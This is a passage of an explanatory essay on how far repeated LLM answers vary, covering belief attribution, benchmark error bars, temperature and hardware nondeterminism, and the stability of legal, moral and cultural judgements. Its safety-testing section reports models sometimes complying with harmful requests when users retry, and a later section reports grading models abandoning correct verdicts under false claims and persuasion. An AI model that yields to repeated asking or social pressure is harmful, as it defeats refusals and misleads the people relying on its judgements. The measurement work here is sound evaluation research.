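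It is less clear whether beliefs change with the character. Beckmann and Butlin cite a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that a model's internal marker of true and false claims depends on the character it is presenting. They also cite Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that a model's representations of truth stayed largely intact when it convincingly imitated historical figures. Beckmann and Butlin suggest such imitations are shallow roles on top of a more basic character. A model imitating Charles Darwin, for instance, may still represent the world as the assistant does.

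There are objections to both ways of counting. If a change of character creates a new mind, that mind starts with access to its predecessor's memories. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, survived an iron rod going through his skull and his personality changed drastically, but most people regard him as one man who changed.

If the same assistant is present in every conversation, it can hold contradictory beliefs. For example, two users might give it credible but incompatible accounts of a recent event. Beckmann and Butlin reply that separate branches of one mind can believe different things because they have had different experiences, much as a person can at different times. This reply doesn't help with the question about *Fight Club*, because all the branches have had the same experience.

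| What holds the belief | Number of believers in 100 one-question conversations | Premise 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | 1 | True |
| The machinery behind the assistant character | 1 | True |
| The instance | 100 | False |
| The thread | 100 | False |
| The character within one conversation | 100, if it is not too thin to count | False |

Rejecting premise 5 blocks the argument as stated, because 100 different answers would no longer show that any one believer was unstable. But a defender could apply the argument instead to the state that all the instances share before they answer. To explain the answers as real disagreement, a critic must show that the instances come to hold different beliefs, and don't just produce different words through random sampling.

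### Twenty questions

A guessing game shows how little a model may have settled before it answers. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) imagine a user who tells a model to think of an object without naming it. The user asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The model names something that fits all its earlier replies. When the user regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits.

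Suppose the replies have established that the object is a red fruit that grows on trees. The model might say "a cherry" the first time and "an apple" the second. A player who had chosen a cherry at the start would say "a cherry" both times. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model never chose an object. It made each reply consistent with the earlier ones, and each reply left fewer possible objects.

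The test works because it repeats only the last step. The text before that step is identical each time, so the network's internal vectors are too, apart from rounding. If they firmly represented a cherry as the chosen object, the model should name it nearly every time. They could still make one fruit more likely without representing a choice, so that the model answers "a cherry" in, for example, 70% of the repetitions. Shanahan and colleagues describe what a user would see but don't report how often the object changes.

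The same idea works with numbers. A researcher asks a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, copies the conversation many times, and asks about one number in each copy ("Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on). If the model has chosen a number and answers truthfully, the rates of "yes" for the ten numbers should add up to 1. A model that always says "no" would total 0, and one that says "yes" to each number 30% of the time would total 3. Either total would show that the answers don't come from a chosen number. A total of 1 is weaker evidence, because a model that says "yes" at random 10% of the time would also produce it.

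Consistent replies don't show that a model has chosen anything either. Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, had models pick a secret noun from a list of 80 to 100 words and answer up to 20 questions about it. A model lost only if it contradicted one of its earlier replies. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided this in 95.5% of games, and the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in 82.5%. But a model could get a perfect score without ever picking a word, as long as its replies left at least one word possible, so the scores don't show whether a model kept to a choice.

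### Choices in private reasoning

Shanahan and colleagues point out in a footnote that a model could easily make a real choice by writing the object down in text hidden from the user. Many current models can do this because they write out private reasoning before they reply. Once "cherry" is in that text, later replies can depend on it, and the model should name a cherry each time the user regenerates the last reply.

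The lottery still makes the choice, but at the beginning of the game, so restarting the conversation could produce an apple. The choice also lasts only as long as the model can read it. If the software deletes private reasoning after each reply, the model begins its next turn without the word and may have to improvise again.

The guessing game shows that a model can talk as if it had chosen an object when neither its text nor its internal state contains a firm choice. It doesn't show that models never plan ahead. A model can also settle on something without writing it down, as Claude did when it represented "rabbit" before starting its line of verse.

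### An undecided choice is not an unstable belief

Until a player chooses an object, there is no fact about which one it is, so a model that answers "a cherry" and then "an apple" has not changed its view of anything in the world. It may still answer consistently that cherries have stones and apples have cores. Similarly, a person can know what is on a menu without having decided what to order.

If the model claims to have an object in mind, the claim is false, but it is a claim about the model. *Fight Club* is different because it had a director before anyone asked. In both cases, regenerating the answer can show that the model had not settled on one, but only in the film example is the unsettled answer about the world.

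Shanahan and colleagues also give an example about the real world, in which a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup tells a user that France are the champions. They compare the model to a person who honestly believes something out of date, although they think it is only playing the part of such a person. If its training data consistently treated France as champions, the model may well repeat the mistake each time it is asked. A model could therefore have a stable answer about football but no settled choice of fruit in a guessing game.

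Shanahan and colleagues extend the point about the game from objects to characters, arguing that a model starts a conversation with many possible characters open and narrows them down as it goes. If those characters would give different answers about the world, the model's answers could vary too. But when a user asks who directed a film, nearly every version of a helpful assistant should try to give the right name, so uncertainty about the character is unlikely to explain a 40–35–25 split.

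### The branching experiment

Reasoning gives instances a better chance to develop different beliefs, because each one writes and then reads its own text. Smolin and Wilder, who inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers to 16 prompts, ran a further experiment to measure this. Their cases were 30 kidney patients, 30 Werewolf players and 30 social science experiments. They tested Gemma 3 12B and the more capable DeepSeek V3.2 at a temperature of 1.

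For each case, a model wrote five separate lines of reasoning about how likely the fact was, without being asked for a number. The researchers then made five copies of each line of reasoning and asked for a probability in each copy. This gave 25 reports per case, or 750 for each model and kind of case. If reasoning made no lasting difference, two reports that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than two that followed different reasoning.

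Smolin and Wilder measured the similarity with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between groups. Here each line of reasoning is a group, so

intraclass correlation = variance between lines / (variance between lines + variance within lines)

Suppose one line of reasoning about a patient leads to reports of 0.50 and 0.70 equally often, and another leads to 0.70 and 0.90 equally often. The two lines average 0.60 and 0.80, each 0.10 from the overall average of 0.70, so the variance between lines is 0.10², or 0.01. Each report is also 0.10 from the average of its own line, so the variance within lines is 0.01. The intraclass correlation is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. It would be 1 if all the reports from each line were identical, and 0 if the lines had the same average.

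The values in the experiment were typically about 0.5, so the line of reasoning explained about half the variation in reports on the same case. This is unlikely to be due to chance. If reasoning had no effect, averages of five reports would still differ a little, but with five lines those differences would account for only about a sixth of the variation. A value of 0.5 doesn't show how far apart the lines were. Lines that averaged 0.60 and 0.62 would also give that value if the reports within each line varied by a similarly small amount.

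The other half of the variation arose among copies that had read the same reasoning. Some of it may be noise in turning a belief into a number. But the prompt for the number also included an instruction to give reasoning first, so the copies could diverge again before they answered.

A second version tested whether the effect extended to decisions. The models wrote 20 lines of reasoning per case and answered all 16 prompts after each one. Smolin and Wilder used the answers about likelihood to predict the decisions, and vice versa. Predictions were usually better, sometimes substantially, when both sets of answers came after the same line of reasoning, but answers given after a different line were typically still useful.

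This suggests that it is useful to look for beliefs in both the network and the instance. Instances of the same network start out similar because they share its training, and they diverge as they reason. There is little reason to treat differences among the 100 answers as disagreement when the model answers directly, but when it reasons first, some of the differences may be real disagreement between instances that reached different conclusions.

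### Whether reasoning reveals a belief or forms one

To produce these results, something that affects the reports must change while the model reasons. If the belief were fixed and each report only added independent noise, the line of reasoning would make no difference and the intraclass correlation would be close to 0.

Each line of reasoning may bring out a different part of what the network already represents. The teacher in Zaller and Feldman's survey had reasons for and against government spending all along, and the answer depended on which ones came to mind. Similarly, one instance might focus on a patient's age and another on his healthy weight. They would then reach different estimates even though the network represents the importance of both facts in the same way each time.

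Alternatively, the model may have had no estimate for this patient until it reasoned. A doctor opening a new file may know how age and blood pressure affect the risk of kidney disease but have no view about the patient until she reads it. In language models, the clearest support for this comes from mathematics, where a model usually cannot predict its own answer before it works through the steps. It seems odd to say that the reasoning merely reveals a belief about the answer when the model could not have given that answer beforehand. Recalling the name of a film's director is different, because the network has either learned the name or not, and reasoning can do little more than help retrieve it.

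Another, less interesting explanation is that a line of reasoning may end with a verdict, such as "this seems fairly unlikely", which the model simply translates into a number when asked for a probability. Smolin and Wilder reduced this risk by not asking for a number in the first stage, but they did ask how likely the fact was, so the text may often have contained a verdict. The effect on decisions doesn't rule this out, since a model could also use the verdict to decide on a bet. Researchers could check by deleting the verdict from each line of reasoning and asking for the probability again. If the reports still clustered by line, the model would be using the reasons as well as repeating the conclusion.

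Smolin and Wilder based their design on a proposal by Macar and colleagues, who treat a line of reasoning as one draw from a distribution and sample many more to explore that distribution. On this approach, a single line that ends in a probability of 0.80 shows what one instance concluded. A researcher who wants to know what the network tends to conclude has to sample more lines. In the example of the two lines about a patient, one line averages 0.60 and the other 0.80, so the overall average is 0.70. That average fairly summarizes the network's tendency, but it may not match the belief of any instance that has finished reasoning.

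## What variation does to benchmark scores and reproducibility

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. A model can answer a question correctly in one conversation and wrongly in the next, so its score depends partly on chance. Researchers can account for this without deciding whether the model has beliefs, but they need to know how much chance affects the score and what they are trying to reproduce.

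### Text, scores and conclusions

Someone who repeats a test might hope for identical text, the same score within a margin of error, or the same conclusion, for example that one model is better at mathematics than another.

Benchmark scores are often steady even when a model's individual answers vary. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues asked several models every question in a general-knowledge benchmark ten times. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B Instruct got 61.6% right on average, and its ten scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. Yet it chose the same option at least nine times out of ten on just half of the questions. Its scores stayed close because lucky answers to some questions offset unlucky answers to others. The larger Llama 3.3 70B was this consistent in its choices on 94% of the questions.

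*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tests how well models operate particle physics software. Ten models attempted its 28 main tasks five times each, and in 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task, the model passed some attempts and failed others. The average scores barely moved, so chance could not explain the main finding that the way models gave commands to the software affected their success. But the variation was too large to rank two models that were only one or two passes apart.

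Getting identical text when a benchmark is rerun doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is sound. If a lucky seed put one model ahead, anyone who reruns the test with the same seed on a deterministic system will see the same lead.

### Miller's two sources of error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions, so the score estimates how well the model would do on the whole pool. This estimate can be wrong because the benchmark contains unusually easy or hard questions, or because the model happened to get more or fewer of them right than it would on average.

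Let xᵢ be the average score the model would get on question i over endlessly many attempts, and let σᵢ² be the variance of its individual scores around that average. If the benchmark has n independent questions and the model answers each one K times, then

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]/K) / n

Var(x) measures how much the average scores differ between questions, and E[σᵢ²] is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the score should contain the true value 95% of the time.

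Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, Var(x) is 0.15 and E[σᵢ²] is 0.05. With one answer per question, the variance is 0.20/500, or 0.0004, and the standard error is 2.0 percentage points. With ten answers per question, the variance is 0.155/500, or 0.00031, and the standard error is 1.8 points. Even unlimited repetition would only reduce the standard error to 1.7 points, because the variance from the choice of questions would remain. Using 1,000 questions with one answer each would reduce it to 1.4 points, and would take 1,000 answers rather than the 5,000 needed for ten answers to each of the 500 questions.

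Repeating each question helps more when the goal is to reproduce a score on the same 500 questions. Because the questions are fixed, the standard error comes only from variation in the answers to each one. It is √(0.05/500), or 1.0 point, with one answer per question and 0.3 points with ten.

Repetition can also help when researchers compare two models. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question, because questions that are hard for one are often hard for the other, and the subtraction cancels this shared difficulty. Suppose both models have the variances above and their average scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is then 2.2 points with one answer per question and 1.8 with ten. A four-point lead would exceed the 95% margin of error with ten answers per question but not with one.

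The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller accounted for this in one such benchmark, the standard error tripled.

### Why temperature 0 is a poor remedy

Apart from rounding effects, a model at temperature 0 gives the same answer every time, so E[σᵢ²], the average variance in score between answers to the same question, falls to zero. Miller still advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this variance. Doing so can turn variation between answers into extra variation between questions, which repeating the questions cannot reduce, or it can bias the score.

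He illustrates the first problem with a true-or-false test. Suppose the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, its expected score is 1/2, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σᵢ²] is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if that probability was above 1/2 and always gets it wrong if it was below. The expected score is still 1/2, but each question's average score is now either 0 or 1, so Var(x) rises to 1/4.

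With one answer per question, the margin of error is the same at either temperature, because the 1/12 and 1/6 at temperature 1 add up to the 1/4 at temperature 0. Researchers could bring the total variance down towards 1/12 at temperature 1 by collecting more answers to each question, but at temperature 0 it stays at 1/4 however often they repeat the test.

The second problem appears if the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 instead. The expected score at a temperature of 1 is 2/3. At temperature 0, the model correctly answers every question where its probability of giving the right answer was above 1/2. That is three-quarters of the questions, so the score rises to 3/4 without any gain in the model's knowledge.

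Lowering the temperature can also reduce a model's score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 software problems in the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark. In one setup, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at 0. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and 0.

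Temperature 0 did not make the agents' scores repeatable either. In every setup, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the runs at temperature 0 varied at least as much as the others. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model put its correction in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it succeeded.

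Testing at temperature 0 makes sense if people will use the model at that setting. Otherwise, the test measures how the model behaves under conditions its users never encounter. Temperature 0 also isn't always available. According to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models accept only a temperature of 1.

### How hardware changes the score

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much rounding alone can change a score. (The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the paper as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.) They ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They tested each setup with two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, and with the more precise 32-bit FP32.

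The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
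| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The 9.2 points is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst setups was larger. But each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.2 points is less than three problems. On MATH500, the same model's score varied by only about one point. The length of its answers to the same AIME problem also varied across setups, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

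No single part of the setup explains the differences. With BF16 on L40S GPUs, changing the batch size gave this model's AIME scores a standard deviation of 3.3 points on two GPUs and 13.5 on four. On A100s, the figures were 5.8 and 5.1. Yuan and colleagues found no clear trend in accuracy, so they looked at the probabilities of the leading tokens, which varied slightly more on A100s and with smaller batches.

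Fu and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with larger batches, using a single GPU and changing the other questions in the batch. Yuan and colleagues instead compared different numbers and types of GPU at each batch size, so the two results may be compatible.

Rounding mainly affects tokens whose probabilities are far from 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues found that the effect was similar in size across models from four companies, four types of GPU, and versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They infer that some models' scores vary more than others' because those models have more close choices between tokens or write longer answers. This fits the large variation that Yuan and colleagues found in reasoning models. Researchers might also be able to use the probabilities from a single run to estimate how much rounding could change a test's score,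 although Fu and colleagues have not tried this.

Averaging many sampled answers can give a more reproducible score than using one answer at temperature 0. When Yuan and colleagues sampled the first model in the table at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 64 runs of AIME'24, the standard deviation across six setups was only 0.4 points in BF16. It was no lower in FP32, at 0.7 points, so most of the remaining variation was probably ordinary sampling noise.

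### Requests that a model sometimes refuses

Safety testers often send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model graded every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request's stability score is the share of its 20 responses that got the most common grade, so 15 refusals out of 20 give a score of 0.75. Larsen called a request unstable if its score was below 0.8.

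For Llama 3.1 8B, 14.3% of the requests fell below this threshold. The figure dropped to 10.4% when a second model graded the same responses, and this second grader's figures ranged from 6.7% to 12.0% across the four models tested. Some of the apparent instability therefore comes from the grader. In 9 of the 154 cases where Qwen 2.5 wrote exactly the same response five times, the second grader gave the identical responses different grades.

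The 20 responses also mix four temperatures, while a product normally uses one. Across five seeds, 5.1% of requests to Llama got more than one grade at temperature 0, compared with 23.6% at temperature 1. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89.3% were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. All four models are small, so larger ones may behave differently.

Larsen found that a single response from Llama matched the majority grade for 92.5% of requests. But the majority grade can hide the behaviour that a safety test is meant to detect. One request for a copyrighted passage led to ten refusals, seven partial compliances and three full compliances. The most common grade is "refusal", but if the true rate of full compliance is 3 in 20, a user who tries ten times has an 80% chance of getting the passage.

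When responses vary, a model shows a given behavior with some probability for a particular prompt and settings, and a test can only estimate that probability. The question "Does the model do this?" therefore has no simple yes-or-no answer. Tests can also only estimate the tendencies that dispositionalists identify with belief, since one response is weak evidence of how a model tends to respond.

### How often rare behaviour appears

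If a behaviour has probability p in each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model shows a behavior with probability 0.001 per sample, the chance of never seeing it in 1,000 independent samples is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. More than a third of the teams that ran this test would miss the behavior, and might report that the model doesn't do it. In a million conversations under the same conditions, it would occur about 1,000 times.

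A count of zero does set an upper limit on the true rate. If the true failure rate were 0.003, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 attempts. Finding none in N attempts therefore rules out rates above roughly 3/N with 95% confidence. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) states that "Zero is not a rate" and cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no failures of one kind in 2,800 attempts. By the 3/N rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%.

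The smaller a rate is, the more attempts it takes to measure accurately. For N attempts and a rate of p, the relative error is about 1/√(Np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences. That means 100,000 attempts for a rate of 0.001, and ten million for a rate of 0.00001. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports rates this low for some queries, where harmful responses appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

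Reichherzer and colleagues offer a method that takes less compute, for developers who have a model from both before and after safety training. In their main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. Two thousand attempts typically contain no failures from either version, so counting failures cannot show whether the training helped. The method reverses the change that training made to the token probabilities and continues past the original model until failures become common. It then measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back. The resulting estimate is imprecise but much more informative than a count of zero. In 37 of 41 tests, it was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting.

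A rate also depends on the prompt. If a model complies with one of a thousand harmful requests 20% of the time, and never with the others, its average rate is 0.02%. A model that complies with every request 0.02% of the time has the same average, but the first model is much more dangerous if someone finds the request it sometimes complies with. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore estimates a separate probability for each query. It finds that the highest probability in a set grows predictably as the set gets larger, and uses this to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested.

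### What to fix, repeat and report

An evaluator should keep constant everything that is not part of the comparison, including the model version, the full prompt, the temperature and top-p, the number format, the serving software, the hardware and the batch size. The temperature should match what users will have. If another model grades the answers, its version, instructions and settings should also stay constant. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 runs of one 95-task benchmark gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because the grader wrote new criteria each time.

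Evaluators should then run the test several times with different seeds, using more runs to detect smaller differences. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, each agent needs nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement and 36 for a one-point improvement. Small benchmarks need the most repetition. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, found that almost 90% of results varied by less than one point over three runs, but the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points on a benchmark of 100 questions.

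Once sampling noise is small, more runs help little, and testing new questions or wordings is a better use of effort. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which increasing the repeats from one to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

A benchmark report should give the average score, its standard error, and the numbers of questions and runs. For a comparison, it should also give the average difference in score on the same questions and the standard error of that difference. Tests of agents should show how often at least one of several attempts succeeds and how often all of them do. In one setup, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% is the relevant figure if a developer can check each result and try again, but an agent that needs to work every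 time should be judged by the 15.5%. For rare or harmful behaviour, the report should give the number of occurrences and the number of attempts, with an upper limit on the rate if there were no occurrences.

### What deterministic serving can solve

Batch-invariant kernels make a model's text repeatable on one type of GPU, but they usually slow the model down. Repeatable text helps engineers trace faults, lets outsiders check published results, and shows whether a change to a prompt, rather than rounding, caused an answer to change. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that results can still differ between types of GPU, and presents a system that makes them identical to the last bit. Calculating in FP32 comes close to this, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. Their compromise stores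 the parameters in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

Deterministic serving is possible at temperatures above 0. If the arithmetic is repeatable, running a prompt at temperature 1 with the same 100 seeds gives the same 100 answers each time, and those answers still show how the model's responses vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that deterministic inference conceals both what models can do and how they fail. This is a strong objection to tests that generate only one answer per prompt, but repeatable sampling with many seeds partly addresses it.

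A benchmark can produce the same text on every run and still have badly chosen questions or fail to measure what it is supposed to measure. Reusing one seed can also hide rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears with one seed in 1,000, a team that tests a single seed will almost certainly miss it, and so will everyone who repeats the test with that seed.

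## What repeated answers show about opinions, values and honesty

Evaluators also use a model's answers to support claims about its mind, such as that it thinks one party should win a lawsuit, values equality more than tradition, or lied to a user. These claims need more evidence than a benchmark score does, because they concern the model's beliefs, values or intentions as well as its answers.

### Hard legal questions

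Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used 500 cases in which the judges of a US federal appeals court had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names because the original rulings were probably in the models' training data. The researchers asked three models which party should win, 20 times per case at temperature 0. They called a model unstable on a case if its 20 answers did not all name the same party. They also tested o1, at temperature 1, on 50 of the cases.

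| Model | Unstable cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 | 50.4% |
| o1 | 14 of 50 | 28% |

These shares make the answers look more erratic than they were. A model that names the same party 95% of the time has a 64% chance of naming the other party at least once in 20 attempts. It would then count as unstable. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of cases that were just short of unanimous. The differences between models are also hard to interpret, because variation at temperature 0 starts with rounding. Claude's lower rate may be due as much to the computers that ran it as to firmer views about the law.

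The flips could mean that a model's opinion was unstable, or that it had a steady credence near 0.5 that a given party should win. Much of the evidence fits a near-even credence. The judges had disagreed about these cases, and the three models sided with the court only 46% to 54% of the time. A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In one case about free speech, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, a vague standard that reasonable lawyers could apply either way.

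If the closeness of the cases explained all the flips, however, the same cases should have divided all three models. Only 24 did, though that is more than the 11.5 expected if each model's instability were independent of the others'. A model could still be near-even on cases that another model finds easy, but the experiment can't show this because the researchers didn't ask for probabilities. They could ask each model, in new conversations, how likely it is that the first party should win, and check whether the probabilities are close to 0.5 in the cases where its verdict flips. The models also reasoned at length before they answered, so each instance may have been fairly confident by the end, even if the network favoured neither side at the start.

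Newer experiments on models that grade other models' answers somewhat support the near-even explanation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that verdicts at temperature 0 varied by 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model and by 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by about 40% on close calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a grading model called Jev judged the same answers five times, and every verdict that changed had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5. A near-even credence predicts this pattern, but Jev attaches a probability to each verdict, whereas the legal models wrote long analyses that a single word could redirect.

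A model may give nearly the same verdicts each time a question is repeated, yet be easily persuaded to change them. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine recent models on 14 grading tasks, mostly with borderline items. When the researchers repeated the question, added a meaningless string of characters or swapped the order of two arguments, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts on average. When they falsely claimed that three independent reviewers all disagreed, the models immediately changed about 27% of their verdicts. When another model adapted its arguments to the conversation, about half the verdicts had changed by the tenth turn. Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest model on the repetition tests, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. On items with a right answer, most changes were away from that answer.

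Disagreement among the nine models before any pressure was the best simple predictor of which verdicts would change. Its average correlation with the rate of change was 0.59, compared with 0.42 for one model's inconsistency across repeated verdicts. So some of the instability seems to come from the question rather than from any one model, which is easier to see here than in the legal experiment.

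### Uncertainty and inconsistency in moral judgements

Moral questions raise the same problem, but there is no court ruling to compare the answers with. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. They measured how uncertain a model was about a choice separately from how consistently it made that choice. Most models chose the common-sense action in the clear scenarios and expressed uncertainty in the ambiguous ones, though some had clear preferences in the ambiguous ones too.

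A standard formula shows why the two measures need to be separate. Let pᵣ be a model's answer distribution for wording r of a question, and let p̄ be the average of these distributions. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(pᵣ) + JSD

where H is entropy and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the distributions differ between wordings. Suppose three models each answer two wordings of the question about the white lie, and each says "yes" half the time overall.

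| "Yes" to wording A | "Yes" to wording B | Uncertainty within a wording | Inconsistency between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.69 |

The total is 0.69 nats in each row. The model in the top row could have a steady attitude that favours neither answer. The model in the bottom row would always give the same answer when either wording was repeated, but it seems to have no attitude to the white lie that is independent of the wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a grading model can become more stable under repetition and less stable under rewording, or the reverse.

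In the largest recent comparison of these effects, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Changing an irrelevant detail or a single sentence altered 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%, and asking for the explanation before the verdict altered 22.8%. When the models replied freely, without instructions, 55% of the verdicts differed, and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of that last difference is classification error, because a program had to sort the free replies into verdicts, and even human readers agreed on the category only 66% of the time.

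To measure noise, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each unaltered dilemma three times. The verdict varied across runs for 3.9% of dilemmas with GPT-4.1 and 13.4% with DeepSeek V3. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the small edits had no more effect than noise. This is doubtful for GPT-4.1, whose verdicts changed after 7.3% of those edits. Three runs also give a verdict more chances to differ than one edited run does, so the comparison understates the effect of the edits.

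Some changes in a model's answers don't count against it. A first-person account comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, so a reader might reasonably trust it less than a neutral one. But whether the model gives its verdict before or after its explanation is not evidence of who behaved badly. A report that GPT-4.1 "thinks the narrator was wrong" may therefore be true only for one format of the question.

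Variation in the answers helped predict which verdicts were fragile. The researchers measured the entropy of 14 repeated verdicts and compared it with how often the edits changed a separate verdict. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. Variation is therefore a useful warning sign, but it would miss many fragile verdicts.

The newest models seem to change their answers less when a question is simply reworded. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine of ten pairs of reworded dilemmas, though ten pairs are too few for a precise rate. Models are less consistent across different but similar cases. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports significant contradictions even when the prompt told a model to keep to one school of ethics.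 Training for firmer verdicts may not help, since *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that models trained on moral arguments they had scored themselves became more decisive but also easier to sway.

### Cultural values and the form of the question

Researchers often give models surveys designed for people and report which country's values the answers resemble. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that such results depend heavily on the design of the test. They gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

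The word "randomness" in the title could mislead readers, because random sampling did not cause the shifts. Khan and colleagues ran these tests at temperature 0 and averaged three runs. A model could give the same answer every time within each format and still resemble one country in the first format and another in the second.

They also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o produced a ranking of 11 countries when it had to prefer the people of one country over another, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when the scale included that option. This is good evidence that GPT-4o would not state such a preference unless forced to, but weaker evidence that the ranking meant nothing. A person with a slight bias might also choose "no preference", and training may have taught the model that this is the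 proper reply. To find out, researchers would need to test whether nationality affects the model's decisions when it is not the obvious subject.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked a range of models 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared the answers across rewordings, related questions, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Large models were reasonably consistent, and at least as consistent as the 165 people who answered some of the same questions. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

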